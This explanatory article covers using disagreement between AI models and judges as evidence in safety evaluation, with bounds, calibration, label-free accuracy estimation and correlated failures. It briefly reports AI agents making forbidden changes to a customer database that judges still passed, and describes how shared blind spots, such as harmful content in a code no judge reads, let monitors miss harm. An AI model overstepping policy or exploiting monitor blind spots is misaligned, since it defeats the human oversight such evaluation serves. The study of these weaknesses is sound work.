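# Disagreement between AI models as evidence in safety evaluation

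## What it means for two models to agree or disagree

Two AI models disagree when they give different answers or verdicts on the same case. Anyone can see this without knowing which answer is right. That makes disagreement attractive in safety evaluation, the testing of AI systems for harmful or unintended behaviour, where finding the right answer often means paying an expert to study the case. A major limitation is that two models that make the same mistake agree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it.

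AI models now do much of the reading in safety evaluation. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and judge models then score the conversation and pass the most worrying ones to human reviewers. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human checking happens on a much smaller scale. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in everyday conversations, checked its judge's verdicts by hand on 300 randomly chosen conversations. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human verdict on safety in 269 of them.

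### An evaluator with 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts of conversations with a new model and wants to know how many contain a harmful answer. Two automated judges, A and B, have labeled each one harmful or harmless. The evaluator also has money for a few hundred expert reviews.

The *pool* is the full set of cases the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, here the 10,000 transcripts. A *judge* is a model or classifier that gives a verdict on another model's output, and it *flags* a transcript when it calls the transcript harmful. A *label* is the correct verdict on a case, which the evaluator has to get from a trusted source, here the expert. The transcripts on which A and B give different verdicts form the *disagreement set*, and the rest form the *agreement set*.

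| Verdicts | Transcripts | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Only A flags | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Only B flags | 150 | 10 | 140 |
| Neither flags | 9,600 | 40 | 9,560 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

The *harm rate*, the share of the pool that is truly harmful, is 200 in 10,000, or 2%, but the evaluator does not know this. Before getting any labels, the evaluator has only the four totals in the "Transcripts" column, which are compatible with very different harm rates. If 400 of the 9,600 unflagged transcripts were harmful instead of 40, the harm rate would be 5.6% and the four totals would be the same. The judges' flag rates, 2.5% of the pool for A and 3% for B, do not determine the harm rate either.

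The disagreement set holds 250 transcripts, few enough for the evaluator to label them all. The agreement set holds the other 9,750, including 70 *shared errors*, cases on which both judges give the same wrong verdict. Thirty of these are harmless transcripts that both judges flag, and 40 are harmful ones that neither flags. An evaluator who labels only the disagreement set will find none of the shared errors. The 40 missed transcripts are a fifth of all the harmful transcripts in the pool, but only one in 240 of the transcripts that neither judge flags.

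The judges agree on 97.5% of the pool, but most of that agreement could be expected by chance. Two judges who flagged transcripts at random, one 2.5% of the time and the other 3%, would agree on nearly 95%, because both would call almost everything harmless. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, which tested judges built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether answers about regulated advice and automated decisions were refusals, then repeated the question with the answers translated into other languages. The verdicts matched 99.37% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.16.

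An evaluator may want to know a level or a difference. A *level* is a quantity that belongs to one system or one pool, such as the 2% harm rate or a judge's error rate. Judge A gives 150 wrong verdicts, or 1.5%, and Judge B gives 240, or 2.4%. A *difference* is the gap between two systems on the same quantity, here 0.9 percentage points. An error that both judges make raises both levels equally, so it doesn't change the difference. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) relies on this in its human re-check of cases that two judges had graded. A case on which both judges gave the same answer adds nothing to the gap in their accuracy, whatever the correct label is. Developers often report safety results as differences. Anthropic, for instance, described its model Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" relative to another model, a statement that doesn't give the rate of misbehavior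 for either one.

### Three things called disagreement

Researchers use "disagreement" to describe differences between copies of one model, between different models answering the same prompt, and between judges of the same output. The evaluator's two judges belong to the last group, but much of the theory comes from work on copies.

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order in which it sees the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes those choices. Changing the seed while keeping the data and the method the same produces a slightly different model. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, studied pairs of such copies and defined the two quantities that matter. For models *h* and *h′*, a random input *X* and its label *Y*:

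error(*h*) = P[*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*]

disagreement(*h*, *h′*) = P[*h*(*X*) ≠ *h′*(*X*)]

The label *Y* appears only in the first line, so measuring the error rate requires labels, but anyone with a set of unlabelled inputs can measure the disagreement rate.

Changing only the random seed used in training can change a safety model's verdicts. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a classifier of toxic text 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 copies that performed about as well as an established reference model. Two copies disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, while on 34% of texts, at least one pair disagreed. The second figure can rise but not fall as more copies are added, so a disagreement figure means little without the number of models and the counting rule. The seed can also change a model's overall score. *Fine-Tuning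 Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for a small Llama model given the same additional training with different seeds.

Retraining a model is easy to confuse with giving one finished model the same prompt again. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a single model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance at a high randomness setting. With that setting at zero, 5% to 12% still flipped. Some flips, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5, came from the judge that classified the answers and not from the model being tested.

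Comparing different models' answers to the same prompt reflects differences in their training data, design and company policy. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four developers prompts written to force a choice between two values. In one, a user preparing to address a company board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. One model might write the paragraph as requested, while another might insist on a warning. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

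When models judge the same output, only their verdicts vary. Zhang and colleagues also had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and each pair agreed about 70% of the time. Judges can disagree far more than this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges to sort user requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Of the requests about regulated advice and automated decisions, Llama-3.3-70B called 81% safe, while Gemma-3-27B called 13% safe and put most of the others under dual-use.

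How consistently a judge repeats its own verdicts is a poor guide to whether they are right. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes and had an LLM judge assess them twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark compares the final state of the customer database with the correct one. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the AI agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed at least 10 of these episodes, and a stronger judge passed 6.

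Two models that judge the same transcript share a single label, because the transcript either is harmful or is not, and both verdicts are right or wrong about that one fact. Two models that answer the same prompt produce two texts with separate labels, so both answers may be harmless, both may be harmful, or they may differ. Zhang and colleagues found all of these outcomes. In scenarios where five OpenAI models diverged sharply, the majority of judges passed all five answers 17.9% of the time and failed all five 5.1% of the time. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), on comparing models within a single application, likewise cautions that different behaviour does not imply a mistake, since a task may have several valid outputs. Copies of a model that differ only in their seed share a label for each text when they classify the same texts, as the toxicity classifiers did, but not when they are chatbots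 writing their own replies.

### When opposite verdicts mean exactly one mistake

Suppose A calls a transcript harmful and B calls it harmless. If the question has one correct answer and these are the only two options, exactly one of the verdicts is wrong. The evaluator therefore knows, before buying any labels, that the 250 disagreements contain exactly 250 wrong verdicts. Without labels, the evaluator doesn't know how many of those errors each judge made (in the table, 80 are A's and 170 are B's).

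Shared errors supply the rest of the mistakes, and each one counts once against each judge:

errors of A + errors of B = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

With the numbers in the table, 150 + 240 = 250 + 2 × 70. The evaluator can observe only the 250 disagreements. The judges must therefore have made at least 250 mistakes between them, but the evaluator can't tell how many more they made. Error rates don't determine the disagreement rate either, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If two models both have error rate ε, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they have no mistakes in common.

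Agreement and disagreement are unequal as evidence. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts from the observation that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be entirely right, whereas complete agreement rules out no possible score, since both could have full marks or none. Even a single disagreement can be useful. The testbed in *Beyond Leaderboards* had accepted a faulty translation as correct, and the researchers found the fault only because they tried a second model to save money and it gave a different result on that item.

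When two models disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is wrong, but with more options both can be. Suppose judges compare two answers and may choose the first, the second or a tie. If A picks the first, B picks the second and the correct verdict is a tie, both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In the other 40% or so of cases, the models disagreed. The rate of shared wrong answers varies with the material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. If the only possible verdicts are harmful and harmless,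 two judges who are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

A three-option labeling scheme can reveal some cases where two judges are wrong. The Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) used three judges and a three-way label. When all three judges chose different labels, they covered every option, so exactly two of them were wrong. People inspected 80% of those cases, compared with 40% of the two-to-one splits and 20% of the unanimous cases.

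Graded scores raise a different problem, deciding what counts as disagreement. A 4 and a 5 may reflect the same opinion. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for the spread of scores that guarantees at least two models differ by three or more points on their seven-point scale. Some such margin is necessary because judges do not always give the same response the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges scored the same response ten times, one rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score. A one-point gap between two judges may therefore be no larger than the variation in a single judge's scores.

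The rule also needs a clear standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a careful rater could reasonably answer either yes or no on some items, so opposite verdicts do not always mean that one is mistaken. Expert labels do not always resolve this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses and agreed poorly with one another, with the lowest agreement on suicide and self-harm. Clinicians using the detailed rubric of *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental-health chatbots, agreed more closely, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The table of 10,000 transcripts assumes a clear standard and an expert who applies it correctly.

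Under those conditions, disagreement is useful for three tasks. The first is estimating, without buying labels, how often models are wrong or how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) does the latter, using a second model's reading of an answer as the indicator. The second is detecting shifts in the data. If A and B usually disagree on 2.5% of transcripts and one week disagree on 6%, the kind of transcript may have changed. The third is selecting transcripts for the expert to review, here the 250 where at least one model must be wrong. This selection is a biased sample, because 40 of the 250 are harmful, a rate of 16%, compared with 2% in the whole pool. The evaluator therefore needs to know which measurements can safely use it and how to correct the others.

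## Estimating error rates without labels

Every disagreement contains at least one wrong verdict, so two judges' error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. This rule needs no assumptions about how the judges work, and it holds for any number of possible verdicts:

error(*A*) + error(*B*) ≥ disagreement(*A*, *B*)

Judges A and B disagree on 2.5% of transcripts, so at least one of them must be wrong on at least 1.25%. Their true error rates, 1.5% and 2.4%, add up to 3.9%. The disagreements don't put a useful upper limit on this sum, because the verdicts alone don't rule out that both judges were wrong every time they agreed, which would make the sum 197.5%.

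The bound is more informative when judges disagree often. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for open-weight models that users have trained further, used three LLM judges to score the models' answers on fifteen benchmarks. Over about 280,000 answers, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 36% to 53%. The two error rates in any pair must therefore add up to at least 47%, and to at least 64% in the pair that agreed least. All three judges gave the same verdict on about 22% of answers. If each answer has only one correct verdict, at least one judge was wrong on each of the other 78%, so the judges' average error rate is at least 26%. The paper bases its headline results on the majority verdict, and the bound doesn't show how often the majority is wrong.

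*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. Suppose the evaluator requires every judge to be wrong on no more than 1% of transcripts. Two judges who met that standard could disagree on at most 2%. A and B disagree on 2.5%, so the evaluator knows without any labels that at least one of them falls short. The full method checks whether any possible count of correct labels would let all the judges meet the standard. It can't identify which judge falls short (in the table, both do), and judges who make identical mistakes never set off the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests treating a doubtful set of labels as one more judge. If the alarm sounds only when those labels are included, either the labels or the judges are wrong, though logic alone can't show which.

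Evaluators without labels sometimes compare judges with a stronger model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used the largest of its five judges as the reference. A smaller judge made a "critical miss" if it gave a low or passing rating where the reference gave a high or critical one. The two smallest judges made too many critical misses to be fit for use by the paper's standard. The next two agreed with the largest judge almost as closely as it agreed with its own repeat verdicts.

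A comparison like this measures disagreement with the reference, which can differ from the true error rate by as much as the reference's own error rate:

disagreement − error(reference) ≤ error(judge) ≤ disagreement + error(reference)

If the evaluator used B as the reference for A, the 2.5% disagreement and B's 2.4% error rate would place A's error rate between 0.1% and 4.9%. A reference helps only if its error rate is small compared with the one the evaluator wants to measure, and the evaluator needs labels to check that.

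### When disagreement equals the error rate

To turn the lower bound into an estimate, the evaluator has to assume something about shared errors. With two possible verdicts, the average error rate of two judges is half their disagreement rate plus their rate of shared errors. The average error rate therefore equals the disagreement rate exactly when shared errors are half as common as disagreements. A and B have 70 shared errors and 250 disagreements, so their average error rate is 1.95%, below their disagreement rate of 2.5%.

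Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal for copies of a model under a condition called calibration. All the copies that one training procedure could produce with different random seeds form an *ensemble*, and each copy votes on whether a transcript is harmful. The ensemble is calibrated if 90% of the transcripts that 90% of copies call harmful really are harmful, and likewise for every other vote share.

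The proof for a yes/no question is short. Take all the transcripts that a share *q* of the copies call harmful. Two randomly chosen copies disagree if the first votes harmful and the second harmless, or the other way round:

disagreement = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Now compare one random copy with the truth. By calibration, a share *q* of these transcripts are harmful, and the copy is wrong about them with probability 1 − *q*. The remaining 1 − *q* are harmless, and the copy is wrong about those with probability *q*:

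error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.9, both rates are 18%. Since they match at every vote share, they also match over the whole pool. Calibration means that the correct answer is distributed like the vote of one more copy, so a copy differs from the correct answer as often as it differs from another copy.

The result fails when the ensemble is overconfident. Suppose 90% of the copies call each transcript in a group harmful, but only 60% of those transcripts are. A random copy is then wrong on 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of them. The disagreement rate stays at 18%, because it depends only on the votes. An evaluator who used the disagreement rate to estimate error would report less than half the true error rate.

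In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that the disagreement rate and the error rate were nearly equal for models trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues found much the same for copies trained on identical data. They tested image classifiers on several standard collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures below are averages over 100 copies trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

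| What differed between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Starting values of the parameters | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The estimates are good, but those for copies trained on the same images are about three percentage points too low. For individual pairs of these copies, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Disagreement also matches error only in aggregate. The expected disagreement is higher than the expected error on many individual images and lower on many others, and these differences largely cancel out.

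The main difficulty is knowing whether an ensemble is calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds pictures from another source. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and on both sets it worsened as they included images on which the copies disagreed more. The assumption that an ensemble is calibrated is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when an evaluator would be worried.

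Kirsch and Gal also object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on a new pool requires labels, and an evaluator who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the critique. However, the practical finding that disagreement approximates error holds up better than the calibration explanation. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, the gap between the two rates levelled off even as calibration kept getting worse, so something other than calibration seems to limit the gap.

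In safety evaluation, the theorem applies most naturally to retrained copies of a single classifier. The toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained with different seeds disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average. If that ensemble were calibrated, their average error rate would also be 8.3%. Judges from different developers don't come from a common training procedure, and their votes may not be calibrated as a group.

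### Working out the accuracy of three judges

Copies of the same judge yield only an average error rate. With three different judges, an evaluator can estimate each one's accuracy separately if their errors are independent, meaning that one judge being wrong about a transcript doesn't change the chance that another is wrong about it.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the accuracies of two judges on a yes/no question, and let *a* be the rate at which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

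*a* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Rearranging gives a simpler form:

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

If *p* is the probability that a judge is correct, 2*p* − 1 measures how far the judge is above chance. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

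Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of transcripts, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of 2*a* − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1's term:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

So 2*p*₁ − 1 is 0.8, and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two judges, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

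The square root also has a negative solution, in which the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three judges who are usually wrong would agree with one another just as often as three who are usually right. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) resolves the same ambiguity in a more general method by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary judgments but less safe for transcripts designed to fool the judges.

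Platanios proposed estimating error rates from agreement rates in a 2014 paper. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) and *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) accept the general equations but reject that paper's solution for independent classifiers. Their objection is that a judge's accuracy on a finite test is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of cases, while the formula often produces an irrational square root, which cannot equal such a fraction. The objection is correct if the aim is to recover the exact score on a particular test. It matters less for an evaluator who wants an approximation, because even independent judges will show small chance correlations in any finite sample.

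Real dependence is a bigger problem, since shared errors raise agreement and make judges look more accurate than they are. Even judges with nothing in common show some dependence, because some kinds of transcripts are harder than others. For example, three judges might each miss 30% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with their errors otherwise independent. If 2% of the transcripts in a pool are harmful, each judge is wrong 1.58% of the time, but the formula gives 1.41%. The harmful 2% of transcripts account for 38% of each judge's errors, so the judges are wrong together more often than the formula assumes.

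A single accuracy figure is also a poor summary when harm is rare. In the same pool, a judge that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

### Separating misses from false alarms

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates a *confusion matrix* for each judge, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label. With two labels, the method separately estimates the share of harmful cases the judge misses and the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. It also estimates the harm rate.

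Expectation maximization (EM) estimates error rates by alternating between two calculations. The evaluator starts with a provisional label for every transcript, such as the majority verdict. Treating those labels as correct, the evaluator calculates the harm rate and each judge's miss and false-alarm rates. The evaluator then uses these rates to calculate a new probability that each transcript is harmful, giving more weight to the verdicts of reliable judges. The new probabilities are used to recalculate the rates, and the evaluator repeats both steps until the rates and probabilities stop changing.

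The running example shows how the second calculation works. Judge A misses 25% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags about 1.02% of harmless ones, while B misses 35% and wrongly flags about 1.7%. The harm rate is 2%. If only A flags a transcript, the two possible explanations have these probabilities:

harmful, and B missed it: 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.0053

harmless, and A was wrong: 0.98 × 0.0102 × 0.983 = 0.0098

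The first is about 35% of the total, so the method would give the transcript a 35% chance of being harmful. The true share in the table is 30%. For transcripts that both judges flag, the same calculation gives 98%, but the true share is 80%, because A and B wrongly flag the same transcript more often than independent judges would.

The multiplication in each line is valid only if the judges' errors are independent among harmful transcripts and, separately, among harmless ones. This assumption is weaker than the one behind the three-judge formula because it allows harmful transcripts to be harder than harmless ones for every judge. Most later versions of the method keep it. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012), for example, applies EM to classifiers and assumes that every pair is independent.

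Two judges are too few for this method. They produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 100%, so the evaluator has only three independent numbers to estimate five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates for each judge. A third judge raises both counts to seven, which is just enough. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) proves that three or more classifiers that differ from random guessing are enough when the share of positive cases is known. The estimation error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. But the harm rate is often what a safety evaluator is trying to measure. When harm is rare, the evaluator also needs more transcripts to estimate how often the judges miss it, because only harmful transcripts provide that information. A pool of 10,000 transcripts with a 2% harm rate contains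 only 200 of them.

Logical links between questions can reveal errors even when models agree. Platanios and colleagues worked partly with a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing is both, so if the system puts a phrase in both categories, at least one of its classifiers is wrong. Their method combines such rules with the classifiers' agreement and, on four data sets, estimated accuracy to within a few percent of the true value. A safety evaluator could use similar rules. An answer can't be a complete refusal and also give full instructions for making a weapon, so judges who unanimously say yes to both questions have made a mistake that comparing their answers to either question alone would have missed.

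### Adding a small number of labels

A few labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka et al., 2025) presents a method that combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. The method also uses the classifiers' scores, such as a 0.55 or 0.99 probability that a comment is toxic, whereas the Dawid-Skene method uses only their verdicts.

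The method treats the pool as a mixture of two groups, toxic and non-toxic comments, each with its own pattern of scores. It uses EM to estimate both patterns, keeping every labelled comment in its known group. It then randomly assigns each unlabelled comment a label, according to the estimated probability that it is toxic. The method measures the classifiers against the real and assigned labels together, then repeats the random assignment and averages the results to get the final estimate. Because it models all the scores jointly, it doesn't require the classifiers to be independent.

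One of the tests, which is close to safety evaluation, used seven classifiers of toxic online comments, 1,000 unlabelled comments, and 20, 50 or 100 labelled ones. The table shows how many percentage points each method's estimate of a classifier's accuracy was from the true figure, averaged over the classifiers and 50 random selections of comments. The regression uses only the labelled comments to learn how to predict a label from the scores, then predicts labels for the rest.

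| Method | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled comments only | 5.95 | 4.03 | 2.43 |
| Dawid-Skene | 4.82 | 4.65 | 4.46 |
| Regression | 5.03 | 2.88 | 1.90 |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.14 |

With 20 labels, the new method is clearly the best. Its advantage mostly disappears by 100 labels, when the labelled comments alone do nearly as well and the regression does slightly better. The Dawid-Skene estimates hardly improve with more labels, probably because the classifiers, whose average correlation was 0.81, violate the model's independence assumption.

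Even an error of 2.34 points is large for this task. The classifiers' true accuracies ranged only from 88.1% to 92.2%, and about 11% of the comments were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 89%. An evaluator with a few hundred expert reviews may therefore gain little from the method when estimating overall accuracy. It could help more with small subgroups, which have fewer labels. On hospital records, with 20 labels in total, it reduced the average error in estimates for particular age, sex and racial groups to between 19% and 42% of the error from labelled data alone. All these tests drew the labelled and unlabelled cases from the same source, and the paper leaves changed inputs to future work.

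### Estimating whether a single answer is wrong

An evaluator may also want to know which particular verdicts or answers are likely to be wrong. With a panel of judges, the simplest indicator is how evenly they split. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests several such indicators on LLM judges. One is vote entropy, which is 1 when the panel divides equally and 0 when it is unanimous, even if the unanimous verdict is wrong. Another is the uncertainty of the label that the Dawid-Skene method infers from the judges' verdicts. This measure gives more weight to a split between two reliable judges than to one caused by an unreliable judge.

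Matt Gorbett and Suman Jana, in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure disagreement without asking the second model for an answer of its own. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and at each *token* (a word or part of a word) it assigns a probability to the token that the first model chose. Low probabilities mean that the second model finds the answer surprising. Cross-model perplexity summarizes this over an answer of *T* tokens:

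perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token))

For a one-token answer, the score is 1 divided by the probability the second model assigns to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B confidently but wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Llama's confidence doesn't reveal the mistake, but Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, so the answer gets a high score.

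The researchers compared the indicators by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless indicator has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of models. Entropy, a measure of the answering model's own uncertainty, averaged 0.59. The models were small, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families.

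Cross-model perplexity did less well on other tasks. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.66 when the answering model had a passage to consult and 0.75 when it did not, compared with 0.73 and 0.78 for the answering model's own entropy. Having the second model answer the question itself and checking whether the answers matched was also more accurate than perplexity on every benchmark. The difference was tiny on MMLU, but on grade-school mathematics the AUROC was 0.90 for matching answers and 0.62 for perplexity. Perplexity takes less computation, since the second model only has to read the answer once. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct takes about as much computation as perplexity, but it did little better than chance on MMLU and the trivia questions.

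None of these experiments used safety labels. An evaluator could apply the same measure to a safety judge by checking how surprising a second model finds the verdict "harmless", but would first need labelled transcripts to find out whether surprise predicts the judge's mistakes. AUROC also measures only how well an indicator ranks answers. It can be 0.73 whether 5% or 50% of the answers are wrong, so the indicator can help an evaluator decide what to check first but doesn't provide an error rate. The ranking can fail when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B read the answers that Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, gave to trivia questions accompanied by a passage. The AUROC was 0.42, which means that wrong answers tended to surprise Qwen2.5-7B less than right ones.

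## Checking whether models agree because they share mistakes

The three-judge formula estimates accuracy from how often judges agree, so agreeing on a wrong verdict raises their estimated accuracy. A small change to the earlier example shows how large this effect can be. In that example, judges 1, 2 and 3 had accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and made independent errors. Suppose instead that all three give the same wrong verdict on 10% of transcripts, perhaps because the harmful content is in a code that none of them can read. On the other 90%, their accuracies are unchanged and their errors are still independent.

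Their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%, but their agreement rises. Judges 1 and 2 used to agree on 74% of transcripts, and now they agree on more:

agreement = 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 = 0.766

The other two pairs rise from 0.66 to 0.694 and from 0.62 to 0.658. The values of 2*a* − 1 are then 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316, which gives for judge 1:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.532 × 0.388 ÷ 0.316 = 0.653

This corresponds to an accuracy of 90.4%, more than nine points too high. The evaluator would conclude that judge 1 was as accurate as before. The evaluator can't detect the error from the agreement rates, because they would be the same if all three judges had been right on that 10%. The judges' accuracies would then be 91%, 82% and 73%, close to what the formula gives.

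Shared errors can also make a good judge look bad. Suppose only judges 2 and 3 share the wrong verdicts on that 10%, while judge 1 stays 90% accurate throughout. The two weaker judges then agree more often than their accuracies would explain, and judge 1 looks like the outlier.

| Judge | True accuracy, all three share errors | Formula | True accuracy, only 2 and 3 share errors | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
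| 1 | 81% | 90.4% | 90% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 72% | 82.9% | 72% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 63% | 74.0% | 63% | 71.6% |

In the second case the formula even ranks the judges wrongly, putting judge 2 well ahead of judge 1.

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, proved that more unlabelled data can't remove the bias caused by dependence the formula ignores. With a larger panel, they calculate a judge's accuracy once for every pair of other judges and take the median, which works if most of those pairs make independent errors. In a test on real data, labels inferred by the basic method had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 64.8. The median raised it to 68.1, and using the same amount of labelled data raised it to 71.8. The median doesn't help when the whole panel shares a blind spot, because then no pair makes independent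 errors.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions give. Some advocates also proposed testing safety-critical software with little effort by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed.

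*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 test cases with known answers. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

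Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Programs from different universities also shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes but miss the common ones.

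*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. In 158 pairs of programs by different agents, both programs failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

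Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removes failures that occur in only one of the three programs, but not those that two of them share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on a wider set of 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%. The researchers also read the code and found that programs failing different tests often contained the same fault. Disagreement between two models therefore doesn't show that they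 were right or wrong for different reasons.

### Separating shared errors from ordinary agreement

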